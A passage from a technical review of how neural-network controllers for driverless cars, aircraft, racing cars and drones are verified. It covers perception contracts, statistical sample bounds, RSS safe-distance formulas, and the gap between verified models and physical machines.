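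For the landing, their algorithm starts with a wide range of daylight levels and sun angles, then discards the conditions in which the estimates are too poor for a proof. One discarded region had nearly normal daylight, but glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find the landmarks. In simulation, all 30 landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the discarded conditions violated it.

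### Who establishes the bound

The proof of correctness is only as good as the evidence for conformance, and in these studies that evidence comes from samples. For the landing system, Li and colleagues compared about 40,000 estimates with the true state and found that 92.4% were within the contract. They use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for chance. If a share p̂ of n samples conforms, the true share p satisfies, with confidence 1 − δ,

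p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

A margin of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples. With 40,000 samples, the true share would be at least 91.5%. The inequality requires fresh samples, but the algorithm had already used these to fit the contract, so the 91.5% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

The theorem assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract, so even 91.5% is well short. In the 30 successful landings, about 98.6% of roughly 30,000 estimates conformed, an average of about 14 violations per landing. The aircraft still landed safely because a brief error usually does little harm, but the theorem does not account for this. For the racing drone, whose perception was more sensitive, the researchers lowered the target to 70% and measured 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions succeeded. These flights are useful test results, but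 the proof adds little to them because more than a quarter of the sampled estimates were outside the contract.

A cruise control system with a camera shows what can happen when the assumption fails. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract in reverse while the car drives. The contract gives the true states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. The paper tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller in simulation. With uncorrected perception, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of these, including every one with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the driving time on average. In the other 12, the true state was not among those the learned contract allowed. The contract had held 91.2% of the time on test data.

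One stricter way to bound the perception error, described in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022), is to take the largest error in the training data and add a buffer based on how quickly the error can change between neighbouring states. The buffer covers the gaps between samples if the assumed rate of change is right and the training data include the relevant light and weather.

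A formal proof of the bound is also possible, but so far only on a small scale. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) prove that a network's error stays within a set limit when it locates landmarks on a parked aircraft. The proof covers one photograph, some altered copies of it, and every blend of these images. A contract for a moving aircraft would need such a proof for every view from every position, which again raises the problem of defining all possible images.

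Contracts still have a practical advantage over surrogates, because engineers can test them on the real machine. A car with lidar can compare its camera's distance estimates with lidar measurements on every trip, and a large fleet would soon collect millions of comparisons. The guarantee would again be statistical and would hold only in conditions like those in which the fleet had driven. Testing a contract this way also requires a perception output that engineers can check, such as Waymo's list of objects, and an end-to-end network does not provide one.

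A contract of this type does not cover missed detections. In one of the rainy scenes that Miao and colleagues simulated, the network failed to detect the car ahead, and a bound in metres on the error in estimated distance cannot describe that failure.

### Pixels and variety

One camera on a Waymo car would produce about 6.2 million numbers per frame if it had the resolution of ordinary high-definition video, 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. That is about 200 times as many as in the largest images Estornell and colleagues handled, 2,000 times as many as in the colour braking case, and nearly 50,000 times as many as in the taxiing case.

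Engineers could shrink the images before the controller receives them, as they did for the taxiing aircraft. This works well enough for a large obstacle straight ahead, but it makes distant objects disappear. At 60 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view captures a scene 120 metres wide. A car 1.8 metres wide at that distance spans about 29 pixels in a high-definition image but only half a pixel in an image 32 pixels wide, and a pedestrian would span even less.

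More computing power and better bounds can reduce the gap in image size, and the computation needed to bound an image has so far grown more slowly than the number of pixels. Faster computers and better bounds would do less to reduce the gap in variety. The most realistic camera model in these proofs varies only the height of the sun over one stationary obstacle in one simulated town. A taxi's cameras also have to handle rain, headlights, reflections, dirt on the lens, and people and vehicles missing from the training images.

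## Environment complexity and the property to be proved

Even with perfect sensors, a driverless taxi cannot know what the people and vehicles around it will do next. A proof about the taxi therefore needs a model of their behaviour. It also needs a property, which is a precise statement of what the taxi must and must not do. Both are very simple in the published benchmarks.

### One obstacle, one intruder

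In the navigation task from ARCH-COMP, a robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must be inside a square goal around (0, 0) at the end of 6 seconds. It must never enter the one square obstacle, which lies directly between the start and the goal. Nothing else moves, and the model treats the robot as a point.

The task is mainly meant to test training for verifiability, which means training a network so that proofs about it become easier. On this task, training with sets of states instead of single points cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA could verify the standard controller only by repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller ones. The robust controller was probably easier to verify because training on sets makes a network give similar commands in neighbouring states, which keeps a tool's bounds tight. The time a proof takes therefore depends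 partly on how engineers train the network, even when its size stays the same.

VerticalCAS adds a second aircraft. Once a second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot to climb, descend or carry on. The intruder flies level on a constant course about 130 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending towards it. The two will meet horizontally in 25 seconds. The property to be proved is that they stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next 10 seconds.

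The networks only issue advisories, so the result also depends on the pilot. For most advisories, the benchmark lets the pilot choose among three accelerations, such as 1/4, 7/24 or 1/3 of gravity. The property should hold for every choice, but most tools cannot check them all efficiently. Participants in the competition may therefore assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

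| Initial descent, feet per second | "Middle" | "Worst" |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight verdicts, and each took less than half a second. The verdict at 22.5 feet per second depends on how firmly the pilot pulls up. By hand calculation, the middle acceleration keeps the aircraft at least 102 feet apart if the networks immediately tell the pilot to stop descending, while the gentlest lets them come within 98 feet of each other.

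These verdicts also do not establish whether the aircraft would collide. The property ends 15 seconds before the aircraft meet, so a verified encounter could still end in a collision. A falsified encounter could still end safely, because a near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally. The "worst" rule does not cover every possible pilot response either, since a different acceleration in one second can change the advisory in the next.

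### Writing other drivers into a formula

In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car brakes in one prescribed way. A stronger proof lets it do anything within stated limits. In KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, an engineer can write the other car's behaviour as

a := \*; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A).

The first part assigns an arbitrary value to the acceleration a, and the second keeps only values between the hardest braking B and the strongest acceleration A. The proof assumes only these limits about the other driver and must hold for every value within them. Because the other car can change its acceleration at any moment, the proof covers every pattern of speeding up and slowing down within the limits.

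The property also has to become a formula. Manganaris and colleagues point out that a requirement to behave "as desired" is ambiguous until someone fixes a formal model and a specification. Many specifications use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic also allows measured quantities and time limits. For example,

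□(gap < d ⇒ ◇[0, 0.5] braking ≥ 4)

means that whenever the gap to the car ahead is smaller than d, the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more at some point within half a second.

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) translated plain-language rules about lane keeping, acceleration and smooth turning into this logic. They then measured the margin by which recorded runs of a racing game and a small mobile robot met or broke each rule. Retraining guided by these measurements raised the rate at which runs satisfied the rules by 43.8% on average. This is testing rather than proof, and the paper does not address whether the runs cover rare events. It does show that people can precisely state some everyday driving rules about the robot's own motion.

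### Deriving a safe following distance

The formula above does not give a value for d. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver assistance company Mobileye, derive one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules about following, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and avoiding other people's mistakes.

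When one car follows another, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and let ρ be the time the rear car needs to respond before it brakes.

1. During the response time, the rear car accelerates at up to a. It covers at most v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of at most v_r + aρ.
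2. It then brakes at b_min or harder, and stops within another (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min.
3. The front car brakes at b_max or less, so it covers at least v_f² / 2b_max before it stops.

The safe distance is the rear car's total minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max.

Suppose both cars drive at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3, a minimum braking of 4 and a maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 7.9 metres while responding and reaches 16.5 metres per second. It then needs 34.0 metres to stop, while the front car needs 14.1 metres. The safe distance is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 28 metres. The cruise control benchmark would require 31 metres at this speed.

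The guarantee has no time limit. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument applies each time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the model in KeYmaera X and proves that it prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash, and they prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. Their model does not promise that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. The only way to rule that out is to keep the car off the road.

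### Why the constants are hard to choose

The front car's maximum braking is unknown, so the rear car's safe distance has to be calculated from an assumed limit. Without a limit, the calculation must allow for the front car stopping instantly, and the safe distance in the example grows from 28 to 42 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of constants is a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and propose that regulators set the values, possibly with different ones for rain, ice or snow.

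Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, object that no single set of values suits all conditions. Braking depends on the tyres, the road surface, the slope and the state of the brakes, and a car in a bend has less grip left for stopping. Some owners fit better brakes, and two cars on the same snowy road may have their wheels on different surfaces. For two cars at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances from 1.4 to 727 metres. The distance is about 40 metres when both cars have good brakes and a good surface, but 695 metres if only the follower is on ice. A car that always kept the larger distance would be safe but of little use on a dry road.

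A car could estimate the friction as it drives and adjust the constants, but the proof would then depend on the estimate. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) notes that, for the car in front, the dangerous error is underestimating grip. If a learned model makes this error, the following distance is computed for gentler braking than the car in front is capable of, and is too short.

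Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses, because the formula compares only the places where the two cars stop. For example, a rear car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, and so does a front car travelling at 10 and braking at 2. Without a response delay, the formula therefore gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car is much faster at first, and by hand calculation it needs a gap of about 8 metres to avoid hitting the front car while both are still moving. The original derivation assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one, which may not hold for a new robotaxi behind an old lorry. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases.

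### A neural network on a one-lane highway

A rule of this kind describes what a safe controller may do, but not whether a given network obeys it. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) investigated that question for a simulated highway.

They first proved that if a controller keeps a car's acceleration within certain limits, the car will never collide with another car on a straight single lane, however long the trip. The limits are based on comparing the two cars' stopping positions, much as in RSS. The other car may change its acceleration at any time, but the proof assumes that it never reverses, exceeds the speed limit or brakes harder than a fixed maximum. The proof also assumes that the controlled car has exact positions and speeds for both cars, reacts within a fixed time, can always brake with at least a given strength,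 and starts far enough away for braking to prevent a crash.

This guarantee holds for a network if its output stays within the limits in every state from which a crash is still avoidable. Prebet and colleagues trained two networks, and neither passed this check. For the first, the verifier took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network broke the limits. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have avoided, and 3,593 crashes when the lead car braked hard.

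The second network was smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and was trained with lead cars that often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car. The verifier, this time with up to five cars in the scene, still found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour that the test runs had missed, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

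Much of the trouble came from the simulator, which did not match the model in the proof:

- The supplied "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second instead of applying the brakes. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks with a real brake command.
- The simulated lead cars rarely braked hard, so the first network never learned to expect it. In 1,000 runs behind a car making an emergency stop, it crashed 996 times.
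- The simulator always gave the car its full braking power, although the written specification allowed for less.
- In 221 of the crashes found with the second network, the car would have crashed even under full braking, which the theorem rules out. The cause was the simulator's coarse Euler steps, and with finer steps such crashes disappeared.

The proof was sound, and KeYmaera X could check it in seconds, but the descriptions of the highway in the written specification, the formal model and the simulator did not all match. Prebet and colleagues blamed the simulator because the specification agreed with their model, but they note that such a document may not always exist. Their formula is also useful without a verified network, because a run-time check can use it to override unsafe commands.

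### Many road users

Real traffic adds two difficulties that need different remedies. The first is computational, because a junction with ten other cars has more than 40 state variables, too many for verification tools that track them all at once.

RSS avoids much of this by considering one pair of vehicles at a time. The car calculates the limit that each of the other vehicles places on its acceleration, then obeys the strictest one. Ten vehicles require ten short calculations instead of one very large one. This works because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that never conflict. If they had also required a car to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another, and they would have had to analyse all the vehicles together.

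The shortcut makes the rule easy to compute, but someone still has to prove that a network obeys the strictest limit in every combination of traffic. In their five-car check, Prebet and colleagues simplified the proof by assuming that, from the lead car forwards, each car drives more slowly than the one ahead. Faster computers and better formulations can make such proofs easier.

### Requirements that nobody can yet state

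Pedestrians show the other difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat them much like vehicles, with possible routes, limits on acceleration and rules about who has priority. A person standing in a residential street might set off in any direction. If she responds within 0.5 seconds and accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, she could move half a metre before stopping. A usable formula for avoiding a collision is therefore that the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her.

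Yielding is harder to define. At a crossing without lights, a pedestrian might take one step into the road, stop and look at the car. A first attempt at a rule might be: "If a pedestrian is waiting to cross, the car stays out of the crossing until she has crossed or given way." A tool can check whether the car is in the crossing, but no agreed measurement establishes whether a person is waiting to cross, or whether a glance or a step back means she has given way.

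Engineers could use something measurable instead, such as any person within a metre of the kerb. The car would then stop for people chatting on the pavement, and might never get past a busy bus stop. A proof would show only that the car obeys this substitute. A car that never moves would also obey it, so the specification needs a rule that the car eventually proceeds, and someone has to decide how long it should wait. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a related point about RSS, which tries to separate assertive from aggressive driving. It considers these social notions that depend on what a particular society accepts, which more computing power does not settle.

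For a child hidden behind a parked car, by contrast, the cautious rule is easy to write down. The car could assume that a child is about to run out from behind every parked vehicle, and always drive slowly enough to stop. Koopman and colleagues point out that this would bring traffic to a standstill. Human drivers slow down when a ball rolls into the road and worry less about children in the middle of the night. A rule that people would accept therefore has to include a judgment about how likely a child is to run out, and a proof cannot supply that judgment.

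### Proving one scenario at a time

One way to address both the variety of conditions and the problem of fixed constants is to divide the operational design domain into parts and prove something about each. Koopman and colleagues propose many small regions, such as dry flat road or icy hill, each with its own limits on friction and braking. Within a region, the worst case is mild enough for a useful proof. The car may still select the wrong region, but it can use evidence such as the weather forecast or a rolling ball to choose.

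Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how to combine results for separate scenarios. One of their examples is an aircraft that follows a taxiway with a camera network developed by Boeing. The method has four steps:

1. An expert lists the conditions, here bright and dark light, and supplies images taken in each.
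2. For each true position and heading, the researchers count how often the network gives each possible estimate. These frequencies replace the camera and the network, so the network's size no longer matters.
3. Combining the frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion gives a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another in a single time step.
4. Multiplying this table by itself gives a summary of 20 steps in one condition. Multiplying summaries gives the result for any sequence of conditions.

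The next table shows the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing along it.

| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
| both kinds of image pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure would not have shown that the system works fairly well in bright light and badly in the dark. Computing the summaries took about 80 seconds, and combining them takes almost no time.

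Watson and colleagues also cover sequences of scenarios whose order is unknown in advance. Suppose that any scenario starting within a set of acceptable conditions fails with probability at most ε and otherwise ends within the same set. Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. This is the probabilistic counterpart of chaining short proofs, and long trips require a very small ε. If ε is 1%, the bound for 100 scenarios is 63%. Keeping the bound below 1% over 1,000 scenarios requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000.

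The results are probabilities estimated from images, so they are reliable only as far as the images are representative. A second example is a simulated racing car on a track of straights and turns, and its controller also has a perfect detector for the current segment type. A taxi would have to infer from its sensors whether it was in "wet road at dusk" or "roadworks", and it could be wrong.

### Situations missing from the list

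Scenario methods assume an expert can list the conditions. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness or a nearby school, give 1,024 combinations, and a city has far more than ten conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that passing a list of scenarios is good evidence that a car will handle similar ones, because developers may end up tuning the car to the list.

Koopman and colleagues suggest a defensive region, in which the car slows down or stops, for anything outside the list. This is sensible, but the car must first detect that it has left the conditions its proofs cover. The software may mistake a police officer directing traffic against the lights for an ordinary pedestrian at an ordinary junction.

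Driving data can show how often such situations occur, if someone recognises them afterwards. By the rule of three, 10,000 hours of driving without an unlisted situation would put the rate below 3 per 10,000 hours with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 10 hours a day, covers 10,000 hours daily, so it could still meet up to three such situations a day on average.

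## From the verified model to the physical machine

All the proofs described so far are about models. To conclude that a physical robot is safe, someone also has to show that the robot behaves as its model predicts. This can't be proved mathematically, because it depends on measurements of the robot.

### What the missing step requires

Let F(x) be the set of states that the model allows one control interval after state x. A closed-loop proof shows that every sequence of states that starts in the initial set and follows F is safe. The proof applies to a robot if every sequence of states the robot can go through also starts in that set and follows F. In most of the competition's benchmarks, F(x) contains exactly one state, so even a millimetre of deviation from the predicted position is outside the model, and the proof, taken literally, covers no physical machine.

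A proof usually has some margin. If the robot's path always stays within a distance Δ of the model's path, and the proof shows that the model always stays further than Δ from the nearest obstacle, the robot hits nothing. Finding Δ is hard because no number of recorded runs can show that a proposed value is large enough for every future run. Prebet and colleagues' highway theorem did not match its simulator even though no hardware was involved, and a physical machine can differ from its model in many more ways.

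### A racing car in a corridor

In an early test of this step, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019, *Case Study*) verified neural controllers for the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, and then used them to drive the car.

The car runs at constant throttle with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and the network only steers. The model's four states are two coordinates, speed and heading. Ivanov and colleagues fitted its constants to the car's measured behaviour. They left out the small angle at which the car slips sideways, because most tools could not handle the arctangent in its formula.

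Ten times a second, the network receives lidar distances instead of the true state, so the model also needs an equation for the lidar. In a corridor with right-angled corners, geometry gives the distance along each ray to the wall it hits. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls depending on the car's exact position, and the tool has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

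The researchers used their tool, Verisig, to check whether a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the corridor can drive for 7 seconds, or 70 decisions, past one corner without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. Verisig proved this for 7 of 12 networks that used 21 lidar rays, the largest of which had two layers of 128 neurons. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of the 100 pieces into which it had split the strip. It failed with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 of the car's lidar.

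In the 21-ray proofs, each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. About a tenth of that time went into bounding the network, and the rest into the car's motion and the lidar.

### The physical runs

The researchers then drove the car in a real corridor of the same dimensions. They tested each of the 12 networks ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the corridor unaltered. The table adds up their counts for each network. DDPG and TD3 are the two training algorithms they used.

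| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unaltered corridor |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

The car crashed in 29 of the verified networks' 140 runs, though it would have crashed in none if the model had matched it. One network crashed in all ten of its runs in the unaltered corridor. The safety standard for these runs was also weaker than the one in the theorem, since a run counted as safe if the car didn't touch a wall.

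The lidar equation was the assumption that failed. A shiny surface can deflect a ray so that it never returns to the sensor, which then reports no obstacle in that direction, so the wall looks like an opening. Covering the surfaces removed most of these faults, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes that still occurred to the remaining ones. The equations of motion seem to have been good enough despite their simplifications.

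With the surfaces covered, the networks that Verisig failed to verify did about as well as the verified ones, at 90% and 91% respectively, so these runs don't show any benefit from having the proof. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surroundings resemble the model, which is a stronger claim than their counts support. The results don't contradict the proofs, because an unfinished proof means that a network's safety is unknown, not that the network is dangerous.

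The effort each proof took was more informative. Five networks needed pieces no smaller than 0.5 centimetres, and each was safe in nine of its ten runs in the unaltered corridor. The two that needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres were safe in only 2 of their 20 combined runs. A tool has to use small pieces when a slight change in the input changes the command a lot, and such a network is also likely to change its command too much when a ray is missing. However, all five of the easier networks were trained with TD3 and both of the harder ones with DDPG, so the training algorithm may explain the difference.

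### Modelling the missing rays

Once the researchers knew about the fault, they could reproduce it in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. The network that had crashed in all ten real runs was then safe in only 24% of simulated runs. The researchers could not train a network that handled the fault.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) added the fault to the model in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. They trained a classifier on 115 of the recorded runs to predict which rays would fail at each position of the car, and set those rays to the lidar's maximum range. They also trained a small "denoiser" network to clean faulty scans for the original controller. They then used Verisig to prove that, with the denoiser and one of the earlier controllers, the car gets round the corner safely despite the modelled faults.

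The more realistic lidar model required much more computation to verify. Verisig had to analyse 8,236 pieces, averaging about three hours each, which is about 11 days on the researchers' 95-core server. The proof also covers only the faults that the classifier predicts. The classifier predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans, measured on the same runs used to train it. The controller's steering on a modelled scan sometimes differed from its steering on the real one by the full 30-degree range. Waite and colleagues left testing the denoiser on the physical car to future work.

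Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used sampling to estimate how much the choice of lidar model matters. They trained six new networks and simulated each one 50,000 times with an ideal lidar, with five rays missing, and with a generative network trained on the recorded scans. For each combination, they estimated the car's largest shortfall from its required distance to the walls, excluding the worst 10% of runs. A negative shortfall means the car stayed farther from the walls than required.

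All six values were negative with the ideal lidar, from −0.04 to −0.09 metres, and positive with the learned lidar, from 0.05 to 0.12 metres. A larger margin in the model also did not indicate a safer car. The network with the largest margin on the ideal lidar had the worst result on the learned one, and the network that did best on the learned lidar had the second-worst result on the ideal one.

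### Small networks on real hardware

In 2026, researchers in Rome and Munich tried another approach, in which they checked policies by sampling instead of computing reachable sets and then ran them on physical machines. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, introduced the method on simulated robots. It was extended for hardware by Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, and works as follows:

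1. The training program makes many slightly altered copies of the network, simulates them all, and moves the weights towards the copies that did better.
2. A checking program draws random scenarios. Each consists of a starting state, drawn uniformly from an ellipsoid, and a random sequence of disturbances. For the more robust policies, these are errors with a standard deviation of 5% in the sensor readings and 1% of the full range in the commands.
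3. If a simulated run breaks a safety limit or scores too low, its scenario joins the training set and training resumes.
4. If no run fails, the policy passes. The program then enlarges the ellipsoid along one axis and starts again, until it can't enlarge it any further.

If a policy passes, then with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios drawn in this way would lead to a failure.

The two test machines were a pole-balancing cart and a quadrotor with twelve states, whose network sets the thrust of each rotor directly. The final ellipsoids had 6 times (cart) and 224 times (quadrotor) the volume of those in which a linear controller is provably safe for a simplified model. Because the cart's ellipsoid has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, both increases make each axis only about 57% longer on average.

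In the physical tests, the quadrotor flew inside a 4 by 4 by 2.5 metre cage, where a motion-capture system measured its position. Both machines ran with and without a high-power fan blowing at them. The policy trained with noise brought the cart to rest from up to 28 centimetres away in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, with or without the fan. The quadrotor flew through its waypoints in both conditions. The linear controller completed the course in still air but failed with the fan on. It was the only controller with a mathematical certificate, but the certificate was for a model that matched the quadrotor poorly.

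*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) varied the network size, using two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. By hand count, the smallest cart controller has 19 weights and biases and the largest quadrotor controller has about 1,600, compared with about 9,300 in the competition's quadrotor controller. The paper's controllers need 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory, and a 128-megahertz microcontroller computes each command in at most 0.26 milliseconds.

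Cao and colleagues also tested "residual" policies, in which the network only adds a correction to a fixed linear controller. In simulations of the quadrotor, all ten residual policies passed the sampling test, compared with seven of the ten stand-alone networks, and the residual policies had larger verified regions on average. As with the racing car, the simulated results ranked the controllers in the wrong order. On the physical drone, the stand-alone network completed the course, while the residual policy crashed at both 50 and 100 decisions a second. They attribute the crashes to the linear controller, which relied on an approximate model of the drone.

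### How many samples the guarantee takes

One standard way to choose the number of samples is Hoeffding's inequality, which Li and colleagues used for perception contracts. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a failure rate to within ε, and accepts a probability of at most δ that the estimate is further off than that. After n independent runs, this probability is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting it equal to δ gives

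n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

If ε and δ are both 0.01, the numerator is ln 200, or about 5.30, and the denominator is 0.0002, so n is about 26,500. If only an underestimate of the failure rate matters, the one-sided form lowers n to about 23,000. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) also uses the one-sided form.

The 2026 papers do not use this fixed number. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any failure rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most between samples, so it requires more runs than necessary when a policy rarely fails. The two hardware papers cite a sequential scheme, which adjusts the number of runs as results come in. Jegourel, Sun and Dong proposed an early version in *Sequential schemes for frequentist estimation of properties in statistical model checking* (2017) to reduce the sample size. *SMC-ES* requires a policy to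 succeed in "well over 1000" scenarios in a row, but gives no exact count.

If a policy succeeds in all 459 runs, we can say with 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a policy with a 1% failure rate has less than a 1% chance of succeeding 459 times in a row.

The 99% confidence applies to a single test, but the training program tests many policies. A policy with a failure rate above 1% has up to a 1% chance of passing each test. If ten such policies each took one test, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 9.6%. Confidence in a policy that passed after many failed attempts may therefore be lower than 99%.

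### Why this is not a proof over all states

Unlike a closed-loop proof, the sampled guarantee limits only the share of scenarios that fail, and the failures could all lie in one part of the ellipsoid. In twelve dimensions, a region half as long as the ellipsoid along every axis fills only 1/4,096 of its volume. If the drone crashed from every state in that region, there would be about a 78% chance that 1,000 random starts all missed it. A drone that often entered the region, for example whenever it turned in a crosswind, would crash far more often than 1% of the time.

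A 1% failure rate would also be far too high for a commercial service. At that rate, Zipline's two million deliveries would have included 20,000 failures. Establishing a bound of one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.6 million runs without a failure, which is feasible in simulation. But more simulated runs only reduce the sampling error. The residual policy that crashed had already passed its test, so a stricter test in the same simulator might not have caught the problem.

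Sampling needs no equations. *SMC-ES* applied it to a simulated humanoid and other walking robots, whose contacts with the ground are hard for reachability tools to handle. Because the test treats the simulator as a black box, engineers could in principle run it on the physical machine instead, and the result would not depend on a model. But flying a drone 459 times without a crash, each time from a random starting state, would take a lot of time, and the drone would have to survive any failure.

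### Fitting bounds to recorded data

Engineers can allow for a mismatch between the model and the machine by adding a disturbance w to the model, so that the next state becomes f(x, π(x)) + w. The proof must then hold for every value of w in a set W. To choose W, engineers record the real machine, subtract the predicted state from the measured one for each control interval, and make W contain all the differences. This comparison is called conformance testing. If every future difference also lies in W, the proof applies to the machine.

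Widening W makes the cruise control theorem harder to prove. Without any disturbance, a follower that holds its speed from the worst start has about 15 metres to spare after 5 seconds. Suppose recordings showed that the real car can accelerate by up to 0.5 metres per second squared more than the model predicts. If the controller did nothing to correct this, the car would travel about 6 metres further and end up 2.5 metres per second faster, so it would also need a longer safe distance. The margin would shrink to about 5 metres. With a difference of 1 metre per second squared, the car would break the safe-distance rule, and the proof would succeed only if the network reliably corrected the error.

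As with perception contracts, engineers need fresh recordings to test W. By the rule of three, if 1,000 new and independent runs all stay within W, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of similar runs would leave it. The resulting proof therefore depends on a statistical guarantee.

One can also compare whole trajectories instead of bounding the difference at each step. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the risk in a second system is at most the risk in the first plus the distance Δ between their trajectories. They tested this on two of their lidar models, the one with missing rays and the learned one, by simulating 5,000 pairs of runs from the same starting states. In 90% of the pairs, the trajectories differed by at most 0.8 to 1.9 metres, depending on the network. The resulting bounds on risk were correct but 12 to 21 times as large as the values estimated directly. The method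 is much more useful for machines that stay close to their models than for a car that sometimes steers into a wall.

### Reachability with errors in the estimated state

The quadrotor in the cage received its position from a motion-capture system, but most robots have to estimate their state from their own sensors. A proof can allow for errors in that estimate up to a stated bound, as with a perception contract.

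Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume that the error takes the most harmful value within set bounds at every moment, and compute the result with the grid-based Hamilton–Jacobi method. One example is the taxiing aircraft, over a time horizon of 20 seconds. They measured the errors of its camera network on simulated images and chose bounds that contained a given share of those errors.

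The proof succeeds with bounds that contain 99.68% of the observed errors and fails with bounds that contain 99.7%. Wider bounds are more believable, but they make safety harder to prove. At one image a second, a 20-second run uses 20 images. If errors were independent, about 6% of runs would include at least one error outside the 99.68% bounds, and the theorem would not cover those runs. Lin and colleagues also found that different settings for the steering formula made the aircraft provably safe with the 99.7% bounds, so a better controller can allow wider bounds.

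Lin and colleagues' other example is a simulated lunar rover that navigates by camera. In the dark, the allowed error in each coordinate grows by 0.1 metres every second until the rover turns on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. One of the rover's controllers is a neural network. For each state, the tool bounds the commands the network could give for any estimate within the allowed error, then assumes the worst command in that range. From the result, they calculate how long the rover can safely drive with its headlights off to save energy.

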